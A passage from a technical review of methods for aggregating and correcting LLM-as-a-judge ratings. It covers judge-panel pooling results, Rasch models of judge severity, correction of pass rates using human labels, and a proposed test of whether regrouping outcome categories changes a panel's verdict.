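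The main test of *JudgeMoE* covered ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, with tasks such as summarization, dialogue and translation. *JudgeMoE* had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for a logarithmic pool with equal weights. The best single judge and a pool with fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors both reached 0.341, and *JudgeMoE*'s lead over them could be due to chance. Across all sixteen combinations, including six added later, *JudgeMoE* beat the best single judge by a statistically significant 0.039, but its lead over the pool with fixed weights remained uncertain.

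Correlated errors again limit the gains. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78, so by the earlier formula the six judges were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Adding a judge sometimes made the results worse. On translations rated from 1 to 5, the full system of six judges had a correlation of 0.04 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for the best single judge. Retraining with two of the six judges raised the system's correlation to 0.16. On the 1–10 scale, COMET, a specialized measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.43 by itself, but the pool that included it reached only 0.16.

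Pooling whole distributions doesn't protect against regrouping. Liu and colleagues tested five rating scales, and each was best for at least one combination of dataset and model. Their tests measured how well each scale tracked human ratings, not whether ratings from 1 to 10 match ratings from 1 to 5 once the ten scores are merged into five. A new scale could also change each judge's weight, because the weight depends on how the judge spreads its probability over the scores.

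### Judge severity and unequal steps

Averaging ratings treats a harsh judge's 3 like a lenient judge's 3, and treats every step on the scale as equal. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, that drops both assumptions. Let $\theta$ be the ability of the system that produced the output, $\delta$ the difficulty of the task, $\alpha$ the judge's severity and $\tau_k$ the height of the step from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$. Then

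$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade }k)}{P(\text{grade }k-1)}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k.$$

Suppose there are three grades, the steps are −1 and 1, and the system's ability exceeds the task's difficulty by 1. A lenient judge with a severity of −0.5 gives the top grade with probability 0.60, compared with 0.33 for a strict judge with a severity of 0.5. The model attributes this difference to the judges, so a system isn't ranked lower just because the strict judge graded it.

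The model cannot estimate any severity shared by the whole panel, because raising every judge's severity and every system's ability by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. Setting the absolute level would require human ratings or some other fixed standard.

Merging grades can also change the estimates. If the two lower grades in the example become one, the log-odds of the top grade differ by 1.12 between the two judges, although their severities differ by 1. A developer who refits the model after the merge could therefore get a different severity from the same ratings. Choi and colleagues use a model with cut-offs, which avoids this problem.

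Katoch and colleagues fitted their model to ratings and pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench. They found that judges favored longer answers and answers from models by their own developer. Correcting for these biases reversed the order of about 10 percent of system pairs. In simulations, the corrected model usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple averages did. The researchers give no estimates of severity or step heights for MT-Bench, and they note that nobody has checked at scale whether corrected scores measure the intended quality. The results support modeling judges' biases in general, but provide little evidence about how much unequal steps matter.

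### Correcting category shares with human labels

A tilt that the whole panel shares becomes visible when people label some of the same outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such labels to correct the share of outputs that a judge passes. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge passes a good output, $q_0$ the probability that it fails a bad one, and $\hat p$ the share it passes. The corrected share of good outputs is

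$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

For example, if a judge passes 90 percent of good outputs, fails 70 percent of bad ones and passes 60 percent of all outputs, the corrected share of good outputs is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50. The formula also works for the verdicts of a panel treated as a single judge.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used human labels for a tenth of them to estimate its error rates. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. But the 95 percent confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and for all seven judges they examined, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge was more precise than the human labels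 alone.

With more than two categories, the two error rates become a table of how often the judge gives each label to outputs in each true category. Solving the resulting equations recovers the true share of outputs in each category. In a simulation, a judge biased toward middle grades sorted 1,000 papers, and another 200 papers had known grades.

| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
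|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Judge's number | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| Corrected number | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

These numbers are averages over ten runs. The correction removes most of the bias but adds noise. In a single run, the corrected numbers for the two middle grades would typically vary by about 37.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of good outputs differs between the new outputs and the labeled sample, provided that the judge's pass rate within each true category is the same in both sets. Merging categories can break this condition. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of acceptable outputs, 40 percent of those with minor faults and 5 percent of those with serious faults. If half of the faulty outputs in the labeled sample have minor faults, the judge fails 77.5 percent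 of the faulty outputs in that sample. If the new outputs are 50 percent acceptable, 40 percent with minor faults and 10 percent with serious ones, the judge passes 61.5 percent of them. The two-category formula then estimates that 58 percent are acceptable, instead of the true 50 percent. Applying the correction to all three categories and merging them afterwards avoids this error, but requires enough labeled examples of each.

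### A regrouping test

None of these remedies measures whether a panel's answer depends on the list of outcomes. A developer can test this directly, without human labels:

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the judges' weights and the longest list of outcomes that could affect a decision.
2. Ask each judge for the probabilities of all the outcomes on the list in a single prompt.
3. Combine the answers with a linear pool, then add up the outcomes that belong together.
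4. In new sessions, ask the same judges the shorter question directly, and pool their answers with the same weights.
5. Repeat step 4 with a reworded question.
6. Report the gap between steps 3 and 4, next to the difference that rewording made.

Choosing the list of outcomes in advance prevents the developer from trying several lists and keeping the most convenient one. Starting with the long list also lets the developer switch to a shorter one later, because recorded probabilities can be merged but not split.

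Here is the test for one output, with invented numbers.

| | Acceptable | Minor fault | Serious fault | Acceptable, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Judge 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Judge 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Linear pool | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The gap is 0.08, and a developer with a threshold of 0.60 would release the output only under the shorter list. The judges' answers must have changed, because the linear pool cannot have caused the gap. A logarithmic pool would make the gap look like only 0.05 unless the developer merged each judge's faults before pooling.

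A single output proves little, since the judges might answer the same question differently tomorrow. Suppose the developer tests 200 outputs, with results that are also hypothetical.

| | New list | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in "acceptable" | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Average size of the change | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Decisions that changed at a threshold of 0.60 | 22 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

If the changes for single outputs have a standard deviation of 0.07, the average of 0.05 is accurate to about ±0.01. The list therefore has a real effect, beyond that of this rewording. Under the λ model, it would correspond to a λ of 0.30. The developer should also report each judge's average gap, because opposite gaps can cancel when the panel's scores are combined.

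With three judges, the original grading takes 600 calls, and steps 4 and 5 add 1,200. With the same spread, a sample of about 50 outputs would be enough to estimate the average gap to within 0.02 and would add only 300 calls. Estimating how many decisions change requires a larger sample.

The test cannot show which answer is right; only human labels or known outcomes can. If the judges give 0.55 with one list and 0.63 with the other, the true value could be near either figure or far from both. The test also misses any bias that affects both lists equally. For example, a panel that overlooks false citations will overlook them whether it has two options or three.

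The test also cannot fully separate the effect of grouping from the effect of wording. "Faulty" may suggest something worse to a judge than "minor fault or serious fault", and rewording the shorter question gives only a rough idea of how much wording matters. Finally, the result applies only to the lists compared. A panel with no gap for "acceptable" could still give "serious fault" a very different probability if the developer divided minor faults into ten kinds.
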